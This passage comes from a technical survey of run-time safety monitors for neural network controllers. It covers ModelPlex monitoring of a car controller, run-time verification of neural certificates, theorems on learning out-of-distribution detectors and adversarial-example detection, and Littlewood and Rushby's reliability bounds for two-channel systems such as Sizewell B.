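Jeannin and colleagues suggest also using their safe regions to check each advisory in flight and replace it if it fails. They model this on ModelPlex, a method that turns a proof about a physical system into a formula that a computer can evaluate at run time.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a simplified car that must stay at a positive position p. The controller selects a velocity v, which takes effect immediately, and runs again within T seconds. The car stays safe until then if

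p + Tv > 0.

If every choice of velocity meets this condition, the car stays at a positive position however long it drives. At 10 metres, with T at half a second, any velocity above −20 metres per second is allowed. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the argument, and ModelPlex derives the run-time test, which requires the controller to leave the position unchanged, reset its clock and select a velocity that satisfies the inequality. VeriPhy generates code that applies the test and overrides the controller when an action fails it. VeriPhy's proof also covers the machine's arithmetic, including errors such as rounding.

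This test examines the network's output, whereas an envelope detector examines the input. It needs no certificate about the network, because any action that passes is safe in the model, whatever produced it. But the model has to describe the real car, so a separate check, called a model monitor, compares the observed motion with the model's equations. The model monitor acts as an envelope detector, since it detects when the car has left the conditions that the proof covers.

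Prebet and colleagues apply these tools to a car with a neural network controller that follows another car along a single lane. They prove that the cars never collide, for a trip of any length, provided that the controller meets a condition on stopping distances. Suppose, as an invented example, that both cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 metres per second. The rear car can always brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the front car may brake at up to 6. The rear car then needs 90 metres to stop and the front car needs 75, so their front bumpers must be more than 20 metres apart if the rear car brakes now. If the rear car keeps its speed for another second before braking, they must be more than 50 metres apart.

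Prebet and colleagues then tested the approach in a simulator supplied with the case study, and found that the simulator did not match the written specification. In the networks that came with it, the "brake" action only lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15 and speed up. They therefore trained a new network that could brake directly. Checking it against the ModelPlex condition, they found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network selected an action that the condition forbids.

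The monitor worked well in simulation. In 1,000 runs where the front car braked hard, the network alone crashed 996 times, although each run started from a state in which a crash was avoidable. With the monitor there were no crashes. (This was a Python version without VeriPhy's guarantees about the compiled code.)

Prebet and colleagues also tried Justified Speculative Control, which selects the network's preferred action from those that pass the test. It applies the test only while the world matches the model, according to the model monitor. The simulator departed from the model so often that this would have turned the protection off in most states, so they relaxed the monitor. It no longer compares the car's motion with the equations, and checks only whether the car can still stop in time from its current distances and speeds. They also had to widen its speed limits, because the simulator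 sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

The relaxed version also had no crashes, but it can miss the kind of exit from the model that a model monitor is meant to detect. Suppose the brakes in the invented example are worn and deliver only 2.5 metres per second squared. The rear car now needs 180 metres to stop, so the distance between the cars must be more than 110 metres. The relaxed monitor still accepts any distance above 20 metres, because it computes the stopping distance from the brakes in the model. The strict monitor could have detected the mismatch once the car braked more weakly than the equations allow, but in this design the mismatch would have turned the protection off. For a safety case, the mismatch would have to trigger a fallback that does not rely on those brakes.

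Some differences between the model and the simulator came from errors in the simulator. With a second network, Prebet and colleagues found 221 simulated crashes that happened even when the car made an emergency stop, which their proof rules out. The simulator computed the motion in steps that were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. Prebet and colleagues assumed throughout that the model was correct, but they acknowledge that this is not always true in reality.

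### Proving the certificate while the machine runs

The designs so far depend on a proof that engineers finish before the machine starts. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, move part of the proof to run time. Their method concerns a "neural certificate", a trained function B that gives each state of the machine a number. B is not a proof until it is shown to meet three conditions: it is zero or more in every starting state, it is negative in every unsafe state, and the machine's motion never takes it from zero to a negative value. If B meets all three, the machine can never reach an unsafe state.

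Checking these conditions for every state is expensive. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with six variables has a trillion points, but the path that the machine takes through them might need only about 100. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check only the states that the machine could reach soon:

1. The monitor observes the current state.
2. It computes a "cone" containing every state that the machine could reach within a set time, given the known limits on its controls.
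3. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the machine continues.
4. If the cone does contain one, the monitor searches between it and the current state for a point where B is zero.
5. Around that point, it finds the region where the same units of the network are switched on. B is linear there, so the monitor can check the conditions with simple inequalities. It then checks neighbouring regions that overlap the cone.
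6. If any check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that, if the monitor reports no problem, the conditions hold along the machine's path throughout a chosen safety horizon, such as the time the machine needs to stop. They call this soundness, which corresponds to completeness here. The proof requires that the cone contain everything the machine might do, that the check on each region be correct, and that each round of checking finish before the next observation. To allow for computing time, the monitor has to check two observation intervals beyond the horizon. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a horizon of 20 seconds, it checks 20.2 seconds ahead.

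They tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another in orbit, with three variables for relative position and three for velocity. A conventional tool verified two small certificates in 50 and 253 seconds, ran out of time after two hours on a larger one, and found a fault in the largest in about 6 seconds. The run-time monitor raised no warnings on the two small certificates and found violations in the other two. On the largest, it reported a violation in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. Some of these warnings may concern states the satellite would never have reached, because the cone includes every possible motion.

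The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100 milliseconds available, but the proof requires every step to finish on time, which an average does not establish. Henzinger and colleagues note that the monitor can take longer when the machine is near the boundary of the certified region, because it has more regions to check. The monitor is therefore most likely to be late when a warning matters most. They also acknowledge that the fail-safe may not act in time if the machine is already close to leaving the certified region.

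### What the proofs assume

| Design | What is proved | Assumed about sensors | Assumed about dynamics | Assumed about the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box check on the balancing machine | The detector accepts no reading outside the box | Error within a known limit, if the property concerns the rod itself | Nothing for the torque limit; the equations of motion for staying upright | The detector uses the same limits as the certificate |
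| Hybrid ACAS Xu | In each box that passed, the network gives only advisories that the table can give there | Distance and angles are correct | Nothing for agreement with the table, but two fixed speeds represent all others | The table's advisories are safe |
| ModelPlex monitor for the car | Every action that passes keeps the cars apart | Positions and speeds are correct | One straight lane, a minimum braking force, limits on the other car and a maximum reaction time | Avoiding the one other car in the model is enough for safety |
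| Run-time check of a neural certificate | The certificate's conditions hold over the time ahead | The monitor observes the full state correctly | The cone contains every possible motion | The designers have identified every unsafe state |

Engineers can test some of these assumptions, for example by measuring a car's brakes or comparing a sensor with a better instrument. That makes them easier to investigate than a general claim that the machine will never leave its certified region. The sensor assumption needs particular care because the network and the detector often share a sensor, so one fault can cause errors in both.

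All four designs also require engineers to define a region or condition in terms of measured quantities. Engineers can rarely do this for camera images, so they usually have to train a detector on examples.

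## What do the theorems say about detectors that must be learned from data?

Suppose a certificate for a self-driving car covers stop signs beside a dry road in daylight. These conditions describe the scene, and engineers cannot rewrite them as limits on pixel values. Turning the camera slightly to the left changes most of the pixels but leaves the scene the same, while a small patch of dark pixels could be a sticker that hides part of the sign.

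In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) describe an image as an arbitrary representation of an object. The same scene can reach the computer as a grid of pixels, a compressed file or an encrypted one. Text is also represented arbitrarily. A language model receives tokens, which are numbered fragments of words, and no limit on those numbers separates questions about medicine from questions about cooking.

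Engineers therefore collect examples and train a detector on them. They usually have many examples of normal inputs and few or none of exits, because nobody can list everything that might turn up. The theorems about such detectors mostly concern whether an input comes from the same distribution (how likely each input is) as the training data. They are relevant to a safety case only if that distribution is a good stand-in for the certified region, which is a further assumption.

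### Learning from normal examples alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study an algorithm that trains on normal inputs and then receives a mixture of normal inputs and inputs from a second, unseen distribution. They call detection learnable if, as the training sample grows, some algorithm's error rate approaches the lowest that its set of possible rules allows. It must do so at a guaranteed rate for every pair of distributions under consideration.

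Their first impossibility theorem allows every possible pair of distributions. No algorithm then meets the definition, unless all the rules it can choose from flag the same inputs. The proof uses pairs that overlap, so that some inputs can come from either distribution. A foggy image might come from the normal data or from a place where the car should not be driving. If outside inputs are rare, the best rule accepts foggy images, and if they are common, the best rule flags them. The training data contain no outside inputs, so they look the same in both cases and the algorithm cannot determine which rule to choose.

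Even without overlap, detection can be impossible to learn. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem for sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. The theorem also requires that at least one rule flags each input and that there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. For standard fully connected networks, they show that detection is learnable across all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness has about 10^1888 possible versions. A guarantee that holds once the sample is large enough has little practical value if the required size depends on a number that large.

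Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen the second theorem in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that detection is not always learnable, even when the detector can use any rule and the necessary sample size can depend on the distribution. Suppose engineers have collected 10,000 road images and a new image arrives that matches none of them exactly. Without some assumption about how normal images resemble each other, the 10,000 images are consistent with the new one being either normal or not. An algorithm that guards against every possibility has to flag nearly everything it has not seen.

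The theorems also show that if a share α of inputs comes from outside the training distribution, then for any learning method there are non-overlapping distributions on which its expected error rate is at least α(1 − α). When α is 0.1, this bound is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 error rate of a detector that never raises an alarm.

### What an assumption about distance buys

These results change if engineers know that outside inputs are always at least a distance τ from normal ones. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a detector that draws a ball of radius τ around each training example, accepts an input that falls in any of the balls and flags everything else. No outside input can be in a ball, because that would put it within τ of a normal input. The detector misses no outside inputs, even with only ten training examples. More examples reduce false alarms, since the balls cover more of the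 normal inputs.

If the normal inputs are the certified region, this is a complete detector built from data and proved correct. Its proof assumes that no exit occurs within τ of a normal input. That is weaker than the original assumption that no exits occur at all, but it still concerns every input the machine will meet, and engineers cannot establish it from normal examples.

The claim is also doubtful when distance is measured pixel by pixel, because an image of a stop sign with a small sticker can be very close to the image without it. Engineers can instead measure distance between the internal features of a trained network, but then they have to assume that those features separate dangerous inputs from normal ones.

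Another problem is that the number of balls needed grows rapidly with dimension. Covering a square with sides of length 1 takes at least 32 discs of radius 0.1. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of the same length takes nearly 4 billion balls of that radius. Real images may occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, which would reduce the number, but engineers would need evidence of that too.

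Other assumptions can replace the gap. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is learnable for non-overlapping distributions if there is a known limit on how sharply the probability density of the normal inputs, or of the outside inputs, can change from place to place. Another possible assumption is convexity, meaning that every point on a straight line between two normal inputs is also normal. In two or more dimensions, convexity is not enough without a further condition on the distribution. It also describes photographs poorly, because the point halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure rather than a normal photograph.

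Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detection algorithm to work universally. A detector could still work in a particular factory or on a particular road, where engineers know something about the exits they may face. Their conclusion supports the weak form of the regress argument, since the knowledge that makes detection possible has to come from outside the training data, but it does not show that the detector's task is as hard as the network's.

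### Why a perfect model of the data can still fail

One design estimates the probability density of normal inputs and raises an alarm where the density is low. Le Lan and Dinh recount earlier findings that such models, when trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, failed to identify pictures of house numbers as outliers. They show that the problem would remain even if the density estimate were perfect.

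Density depends on the scale that engineers use to record the data. Suppose the brightness x of an image lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so that bright images are more common. A dark image with x = 0.1 has a density of 0.2 and a bright one with x = 0.9 has a density of 1.8, so a density detector treats the dark image as more unusual. Now suppose the camera records z = x⁴ instead. No information is lost, because anyone can recover x from z. To get the new density, divide the old one by the rate at which z changes with x:

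density of z = 2x / 4x³ = 1 / 2x².

The dark image now has a density of 50 and the bright one about 0.6. The detector treats the bright image as more unusual, although the images have not changed and the density is exactly right on both scales.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this can happen in general. Their first proposition applies when the density is positive everywhere on a convex set. For any continuous score that never falls below some positive number, there is a reversible way to re-record the inputs so that each one's density equals its score. The proof stretches the scale of a single variable where the density should fall and compresses it where the density should rise. The second proposition covers the case where the distribution must be a standard one, such as a bell curve. With two or more variables, a reversible change can swap the densities of an ordinary input and an outlier while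 keeping the overall distribution the same. The proof rotates a small area around the midpoint between the two inputs so that they change places.

Another of their examples is an image of 15,625 pixels, most of them almost black and a few white. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd, but the almost black pixels are spread over many slightly different shades and the white ones over very few, so both have a density of about 0.001. The only pixels with a lower density are a particular dark grey that is hard to tell from black.

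A detector can avoid the dependence on scale by comparing two densities, one for normal inputs and one for outliers, because changing the scale affects both equally. But engineers then have to specify how outliers are distributed, which is the information they lacked. The theorem does not rule out density detectors that work well in a suitable representation, but it does mean that a safety case has to defend the choice of representation, and an accurate density model is not enough to do that.

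### When detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Making networks resist such changes has proved very difficult, so many researchers have tried to detect altered inputs instead, expecting this to be easier. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a good enough detector could be turned into a network that resists the attacks without having to flag any inputs.

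Suppose a network and its detector together can handle changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. This means that they label the original picture correctly and, for every altered version within 8 levels, either give the right label or raise an alarm. Here is how to build a classifier that always gives a label and withstands changes of up to 4 levels:

1. Give the received picture to the network and detector. If there is no alarm, use their label.
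2. If there is an alarm, search all pictures within 4 levels of the received one for a picture that raises no alarm.
3. Use the label that the network gives to that picture.

The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within 4 levels of the received one and raises no alarm. Any picture the search finds is also within 4 levels of the received one, so it is within 8 of the original. Since that picture raised no alarm, its label must be right. The argument works for changes of any size and for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier that withstands changes of a given size yields a detector for changes twice as large.

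The constructed classifier is far too slow to use, because it may have to search up to 10^748 pictures to classify a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that detection takes much less computing time than robust classification. But the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit the robustness of classifiers. If so, a robust detector would be about as surprising as a robust classifier.

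He used this to check the claims for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. One detector supposedly handled 75 per cent of pictures correctly under attacks of a certain size, while the best classifier handled only 30 per cent at half that size. Later tests with stronger attacks defeated many of these detectors completely. Results for methods with a mathematical guarantee fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified detector is guaranteed to handle 37 per cent of pictures correctly for changes of up to 8 levels, and a certified classifier 39 per cent for changes of up to 4.

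This theorem supports the regress argument more directly than the others because it compares the detector's task with the one the detector was supposed to make unnecessary. Engineers who add a detector because they cannot make the network robust have taken on a problem almost as hard, although the detector does let them handle attacks twice as large.

The theorem applies only to small changes to an input that has a correct label, so it does not cover a car that drives into a snowstorm. It also does not cover stickers or other patches when engineers measure them by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, because that measure breaks the triangle inequality. The theorem does not affect the detector on the balancing machine, which only has to decide whether a reading lies in the box.

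### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many OOD detectors rely on the network they monitor. Some raise an alarm when the network's prediction is uncertain, and others when its internal features for an input are far from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither uncertainty nor feature distance is the same as being out of distribution.

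A blurred photograph of a road sign may leave a network uncertain even if the training data contained many blurred photographs. Conversely, Cheng and colleagues' digit-reading network confidently labelled pictures of clothing. Li and colleagues conclude that this mismatch between uncertainty and unfamiliarity causes errors that cannot be eliminated. Larger models, more data, better estimates of uncertainty and training on examples of outliers do not fix it, because they leave the detector's objective unchanged.

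Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would leave a safety case with a further problem. Safety usually depends on whether the output is wrong, or at least on whether a proof covers it. A network can label an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly, so knowing that an image came from the training distribution does not establish that the output is right. At best, it lets engineers apply the error rate they measured on similar images.

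Two lines of theory avoid this problem by aiming for few errors directly, without first trying to decide whether an input is unusual.

### Learning when to abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study a classifier that can decline to answer. It learns from labelled examples drawn from one distribution, P, and then receives a batch of unlabelled inputs from another distribution, Q, which can be anything. Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier, then searches for a second one that agrees with the first on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

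Suppose the task is to learn the range of temperatures at which a chemical is stable. In the training examples, it is stable at 12 and 18 degrees and unstable at 5 and 25. The first classifier predicts that it is stable between 12 and 18. If many inputs in the batch are at 20 degrees, the algorithm finds that a range from 12 to 22 fits the training examples equally well but gives a different answer at 20. It therefore rejects every input above 18 and up to 22.

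The algorithm provably leaves few errors among the inputs it accepts. The true rule belongs to the class of rules that the algorithm searches, and it agrees with all the training examples. If the first classifier were wrong on too many accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm would have found a disagreement and continued. The algorithm also rejects few normal inputs, because it never rejects a training example and new inputs from P resemble the training examples.

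For a class of rules with VC dimension d, and n examples from each distribution, the guarantee uses the quantity

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier accepts and misclassifies at most 2ε* of inputs from Q and rejects at most ε* of inputs from P. If the classifier only has to learn a range of temperatures, the VC dimension d is 2. In that case, with n = 10,000 examples from each distribution and 99 per cent confidence, the guarantee allows up to 26 per cent errors and 13 per cent rejections. With a million examples from each, it allows about 3.1 and 1.5 per cent. To guarantee an error rate of one in a million, engineers would need more than 2 × 10^15 examples. Results in practice may be much better than the guarantee, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can improve on √(d/n) by more than constant and logarithmic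 factors.

The guarantee does not limit how many inputs from Q the classifier rejects. If operating conditions have nothing in common with the training data, the classifier may reject every input, and the fallback must then handle them all.

The algorithm needs a batch because some errors can't be detected from single inputs. If an attacker finds one picture that the network gets wrong and sends it a thousand times, a detector that checks each picture separately and accepts the first copy will accept them all. Rejectron can detect an unusual concentration of similar inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from COVID-19 patients, which might each look normal to a system trained before 2019 but suspicious as a group. Relying on a batch also means that the algorithm can miss a rare exit. If only one input in the batch is at 20 degrees, the disagreement there may be too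 small to trigger a rejection.

### When passing the test certifies low error

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that accepts or rejects a whole batch. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. It must meet two requirements, both with high probability:

- If it accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε in the new conditions, whatever those conditions are.
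- If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The second requirement rules out a learner that always rejects. Klivans and colleagues call the first requirement soundness and the second completeness, so their "soundness" is closer than their "completeness" to what a complete detector provides.

One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of the input variables and of products of those variables. It rejects the batch of new data if its moments differ from those of the training data. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training examples and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training data are also close on the new data. The true rule need not be a polynomial, but the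 argument works if the rule lies between two polynomials that are close together on average.

This test can be much easier than checking whether the distribution has changed. Klivans and colleagues note that even in simple cases, a general test of whether two distributions are close needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their learner can ignore any change that does not affect the classifier's error rate.

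This is the most important of the positive results for the regress argument, whose second premise was that nobody has proved the detector complete. The result proves that acceptance implies a low error rate, and it requires no assumption about which inputs the new conditions will produce. The guarantee is weaker than completeness because it covers only the average. If the learner accepts a million inputs with ε at 1 per cent, as many as 10,000 outputs may be wrong, with no indication of which ones.

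The efficient methods also assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction, and that the true rule is of a simple type, such as a flat boundary between two classes or a small decision tree. Photographs and sentences do not meet these assumptions. Computing time is a further limit, because 100 variables have about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4 and about 47 trillion up to degree 10. For some types of rule, including those where one class forms a convex region, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner needs time exponential in the number of variables, although faster methods exist for ordinary learning. Rejectron can also be very slow when its class of rules is complicated, because it must repeatedly find the best-fitting rule in that class.

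### What remains when the guarantee holds

Both guarantees assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. Suppose a country changes the meaning of a road sign. The images look the same, so any test that uses only unlabelled images will pass, but the network's answers for that sign are now wrong. Klivans and colleagues have a version of their result for cases where no rule in the class is perfect, which uses a quantity λ, the smallest total error that any single rule in the class makes on the training data and the new data combined. No learner of this kind can guarantee an error rate below a constant multiple of λ. Engineers cannot measure λ without labels from the new conditions, so the safety case needs some other argument that λ is small.

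The need for batches is a problem for a machine that acts continuously. If the balancing machine takes a reading every 20 milliseconds, collecting 10,000 readings takes 200 seconds, and the rod would fall long before then. Successive readings also depend on each other, but the theorems assume independent samples. Engineers could use one batch to decide which inputs to accept, then apply that decision to later inputs one at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works if the later inputs come from the same distribution as the batch. The engineers must then assume that conditions have not changed since they collected the batch. This is much like their original assumption, but it covers a shorter period, and they can renew the evidence for it by collecting another batch.

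## Is a simpler checker easier to trust, and how much does that buy?

The detector on the balancing machine makes four comparisons, and an engineer can read all its code in a minute or two. Nobody can check a road-sign recognition network that way. So someone can accept that a detector needs its own justification and still reject the strong form of the regress argument, because a simple component is much easier to justify than a complicated one.

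This reply does not show how much safer the detector makes the machine. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) supply the missing step in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They combine the failure rate of a complicated component with the probability that a simple one contains any dangerous fault to get an upper limit on how often the pair fails.

### Why multiplying two failure probabilities goes wrong

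Their work grew out of the difficulty of assessing the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. A demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. The protection fails only if both systems fail on the same demand.

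Suppose the secondary system also fails on one demand in 1,000. Engineers can multiply the two figures, and conclude that both systems fail together on one demand in a million, only if the failures are independent. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that engineers cannot assume independence.

The usual explanation is that some demands are harder to handle than others. For example, suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each system fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Even if neither failure affects the other, both systems fail on one hard demand in 100, which is one demand in 10,000 overall. This is a hundred times the rate of one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

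In general, the probability that two systems both fail is the product of their failure probabilities plus a covariance, which measures how far the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby note that engineers typically do not know this covariance and cannot easily estimate it. For example, if a network misreads road signs in fog and a learned detector often fails to flag foggy images, their individual error rates do not determine how often both are wrong.

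### What changes when one component may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's solution is to describe the simple component by its probability of imperfection, which is an assessor's probability that it contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. A perfect component in this sense never has a critical failure, though it may depart from a detailed specification in harmless ways. A component with a valid proof of correctness can still be imperfect, because the specification used in the proof may be wrong.

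Failure is an event on a particular demand, whereas imperfection is a property of the component as a whole. Fog can make a failure more likely today, but it cannot affect whether a program finished last year contains a fault.

Call the complicated component A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The argument for a pair like the one at Sizewell B has three steps:

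1. The pair fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability that the pair fails is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. For known values of pA and pB, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails on this demand. The probability in step 2 is therefore pA × pB.

If pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01, the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Step 2 is very cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. With this assumption, there is no need to estimate the covariance.

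In practice an assessor does not know pA and pB exactly, and evidence about one can affect beliefs about the other. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and B's design may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both components. They suggest 0.00001 as a plausible and cautious value for C. In the example, this doubles the limit to about 0.00002.

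### The bound for a monitored system

An aircraft in flight can't shut down and stay off as a reactor can, so Littlewood and Rushby also analyse a design in which A alone operates the system and B is a monitor that can only raise an alarm. Some larger system must then respond, for example by switching to a spare. This design is much closer to an envelope detector and its fallback.

A now runs continuously, so its failures have a rate per hour, fA. Let pB1 be the probability that the monitor contains a fault that could make it miss a failure of A. Over a very short time δt,

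P(A fails and B misses it) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = (fA × δt) × pB1.

Dividing by δt gives an upper bound of fA × pB1 on the rate of missed failures. The inequality holds because a monitor that misses a failure must be imperfect. The next step uses the same independence as before.

The assessor then replaces the unknown values with estimates, FA and PB1. Littlewood and Rushby think that beliefs about the two can reasonably be independent, because a complicated control program and a simple check on a safety property are such different things. But A and B may still share parts, such as a sensor. They put failures from this source into a separate rate, M1, and leave them out of FA and PB1. The result is

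rate of missed failures ≤ M1 + FA × PB1.

Suppose that FA is 0.0001 per hour, PB1 is 0.001 and M1 is 0.000001 per hour. The value for PB1 is Littlewood and Rushby's example of a relatively modest claim for a monitor, and the other two values are invented. FA × PB1 is 0.0000001 per hour, and adding M1 gives a limit of 0.0000011 per hour, or about one missed failure in 900,000 hours. The table shows how the limit changes when only one value changes.

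| Case | Missed failures per million hours, at most |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 101 |
| Starting values | 1.1 |
| Monitor certain to be perfect (PB1 = 0) | 1.0 |
| Monitor ten times as likely to be imperfect (PB1 = 0.01) | 2.0 |
| Half as many failures from shared parts (M1 = 0.0000005) | 0.6 |

The monitor reduces the limit by a factor of about 90 even though nobody has proved it perfect, which is a strong argument against the claim that an unproved detector gains nothing. Shared parts account for about 91 per cent of the remaining limit, so even proving the monitor perfect would reduce the limit by only 9 per cent. This suggests that engineers would do better to give the monitor its own sensor than to keep checking the monitor.

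The reply depends on the value of PB1, which is difficult to support. Engineers can estimate FA by counting failures, but they cannot do this for PB1, because a single missed failure proves that the monitor is imperfect. The evidence has to come from the monitor's simplicity, from proofs about its code and from tests that find nothing wrong. Engineers could also use a tool that generates the monitor from a formal statement of the property. For a pair like the one at Sizewell B, Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a simple, thoroughly verified component, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities.

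### How a shared part can defeat a monitor

On the balancing machine, the network and the detector both read the angle sensor. If the sensor sticks at 0.2 radians while the rod falls to 0.6, the detector accepts the reading and the network issues a command for a nearly upright rod. This can happen even if the detector's code is perfect, so the failure belongs in M1. A second angle sensor for the detector would help, although a fault in a shared power supply or mounting could still affect both sensors.

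The software that processes a sensor's readings can cause the same problem. Littlewood and Rushby attribute a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from measurements of the wing's angle to the airflow. The aircraft did not have a different program as a backup.

Their main example is an Airbus A340 that was flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. Two of its four engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, and the tanks for the other two were very low. There was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

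Two computers control the pumps that move fuel between the tanks. They compare their condition, and the "healthiest" one sends commands over the aircraft's data bus, a shared line that carries messages between systems. Both computers had known faults but still met the minimum requirements for flight. The one selected as healthiest could not send anything over the bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps.

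A separate unit measured the fuel levels and gave a warning when they were low. But the computer that displays warnings to the crew ignored this warning unless both control computers had failed. The incident report did not explain this rule. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that it was meant to avoid false alarms, because a working control computer has more sensor data and can judge the fuel levels more accurately.

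The monitor had its own fuel measurements but still depended on the aircraft's check of which control computers were healthy. That check gave the wrong result, which caused both the pumping system and the warning to fail. An engineer who looked only for shared sensors and wiring could have missed this shared dependence.

Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring a property taken directly from the safety case, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel among the tanks, rather than a detailed software requirement. Critical software usually meets its requirements, and the mistake is often in the requirements themselves. A check on fuel distribution could have raised an alarm quite early in the flight, and they think it unlikely to cause many false alarms.

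### What the bound gives an envelope detector

The bound applies to an envelope detector if exits from the certified region take the place of failures of A. A perfect detector is then one that is complete in practice, including its compiled code. The rate of missed exits is at most M1 + e × PB1, where e is the rate of exits. If exits occur once in 1,000 hours, as in the earlier invented example, and PB1 is 0.001, the detector's own faults contribute at most one missed exit in a million hours. The fallback can still fail after a correct alarm, which the harm formula includes separately.

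The four comparisons on the balancing machine are a good candidate for a small PB1. They would be imperfect mainly because of mistakes like those described earlier, such as a mistyped limit, a mishandled "not a number" value or a rounded reading, and engineers can look for each of these.

If a detector is known to miss some exits, PB1 is 1, even if the detector catches 95 per cent of them. The bound is then M1 + e, which is no better than having no detector. This applies to almost any detector trained on images, because tests nearly always find exits that it misses.

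The harm formula did give credit to a detector that missed 5 per cent of exits, because it used the miss rate directly. Engineers who use the formula need to know the miss rate for the exits that will occur in operation. They cannot just take it from a convenient set of test images, because the conditions that cause exits may also be those in which the detector performs worst. The main advantage of using a probability of imperfection was that it avoided this problem.

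### Allowing for a detector that is almost perfect

A component that would fail once in a billion years of use does not meet the standard of perfection. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) relax this standard for pairs like the one at Sizewell B. They call a component quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on a demand is no more than a very small number ε. Engineers can choose ε so that the component will probably never fail during its service life. For example, if a reactor's protection system faces two demands a year for 50 years, they need an ε of about 0.0001 to be 99 per cent confident that it will handle all 100 correctly.

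Let pB now be the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect. The new limit on the probability that the pair fails is

ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The second term has the same form as before. The first covers the case where B is quasi-perfect but still fails. It does not include pA because, in the worst case, B's rare failures all happen on demands where A also fails. With pA at 0.001, pB at 0.01 and ε at 0.0000001, the limit is about 0.00001, almost the same as the limit based on perfection. With ε at 0.0001, the limit is about 0.00011, nearly all of it from the first term. An ε that is small enough for one reactor's lifetime can therefore still be too large for a demanding safety target.

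A simpler checker helps mainly by making testing more informative. No finite number of tests without a failure can show whether a component is perfect or just fails extremely rarely. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, 90 per cent of the programs that a team might produce are perfect, 7.4 per cent fail on more than about one demand in 730, and the other 2.6 per cent have unknown failure rates. The worst-case probability that a program is imperfect is 2.8 per cent after 100,000 tests without a failure, and still 2.8 per cent after ten million, because programs in the last group may fail too rarely for the tests to expose them.

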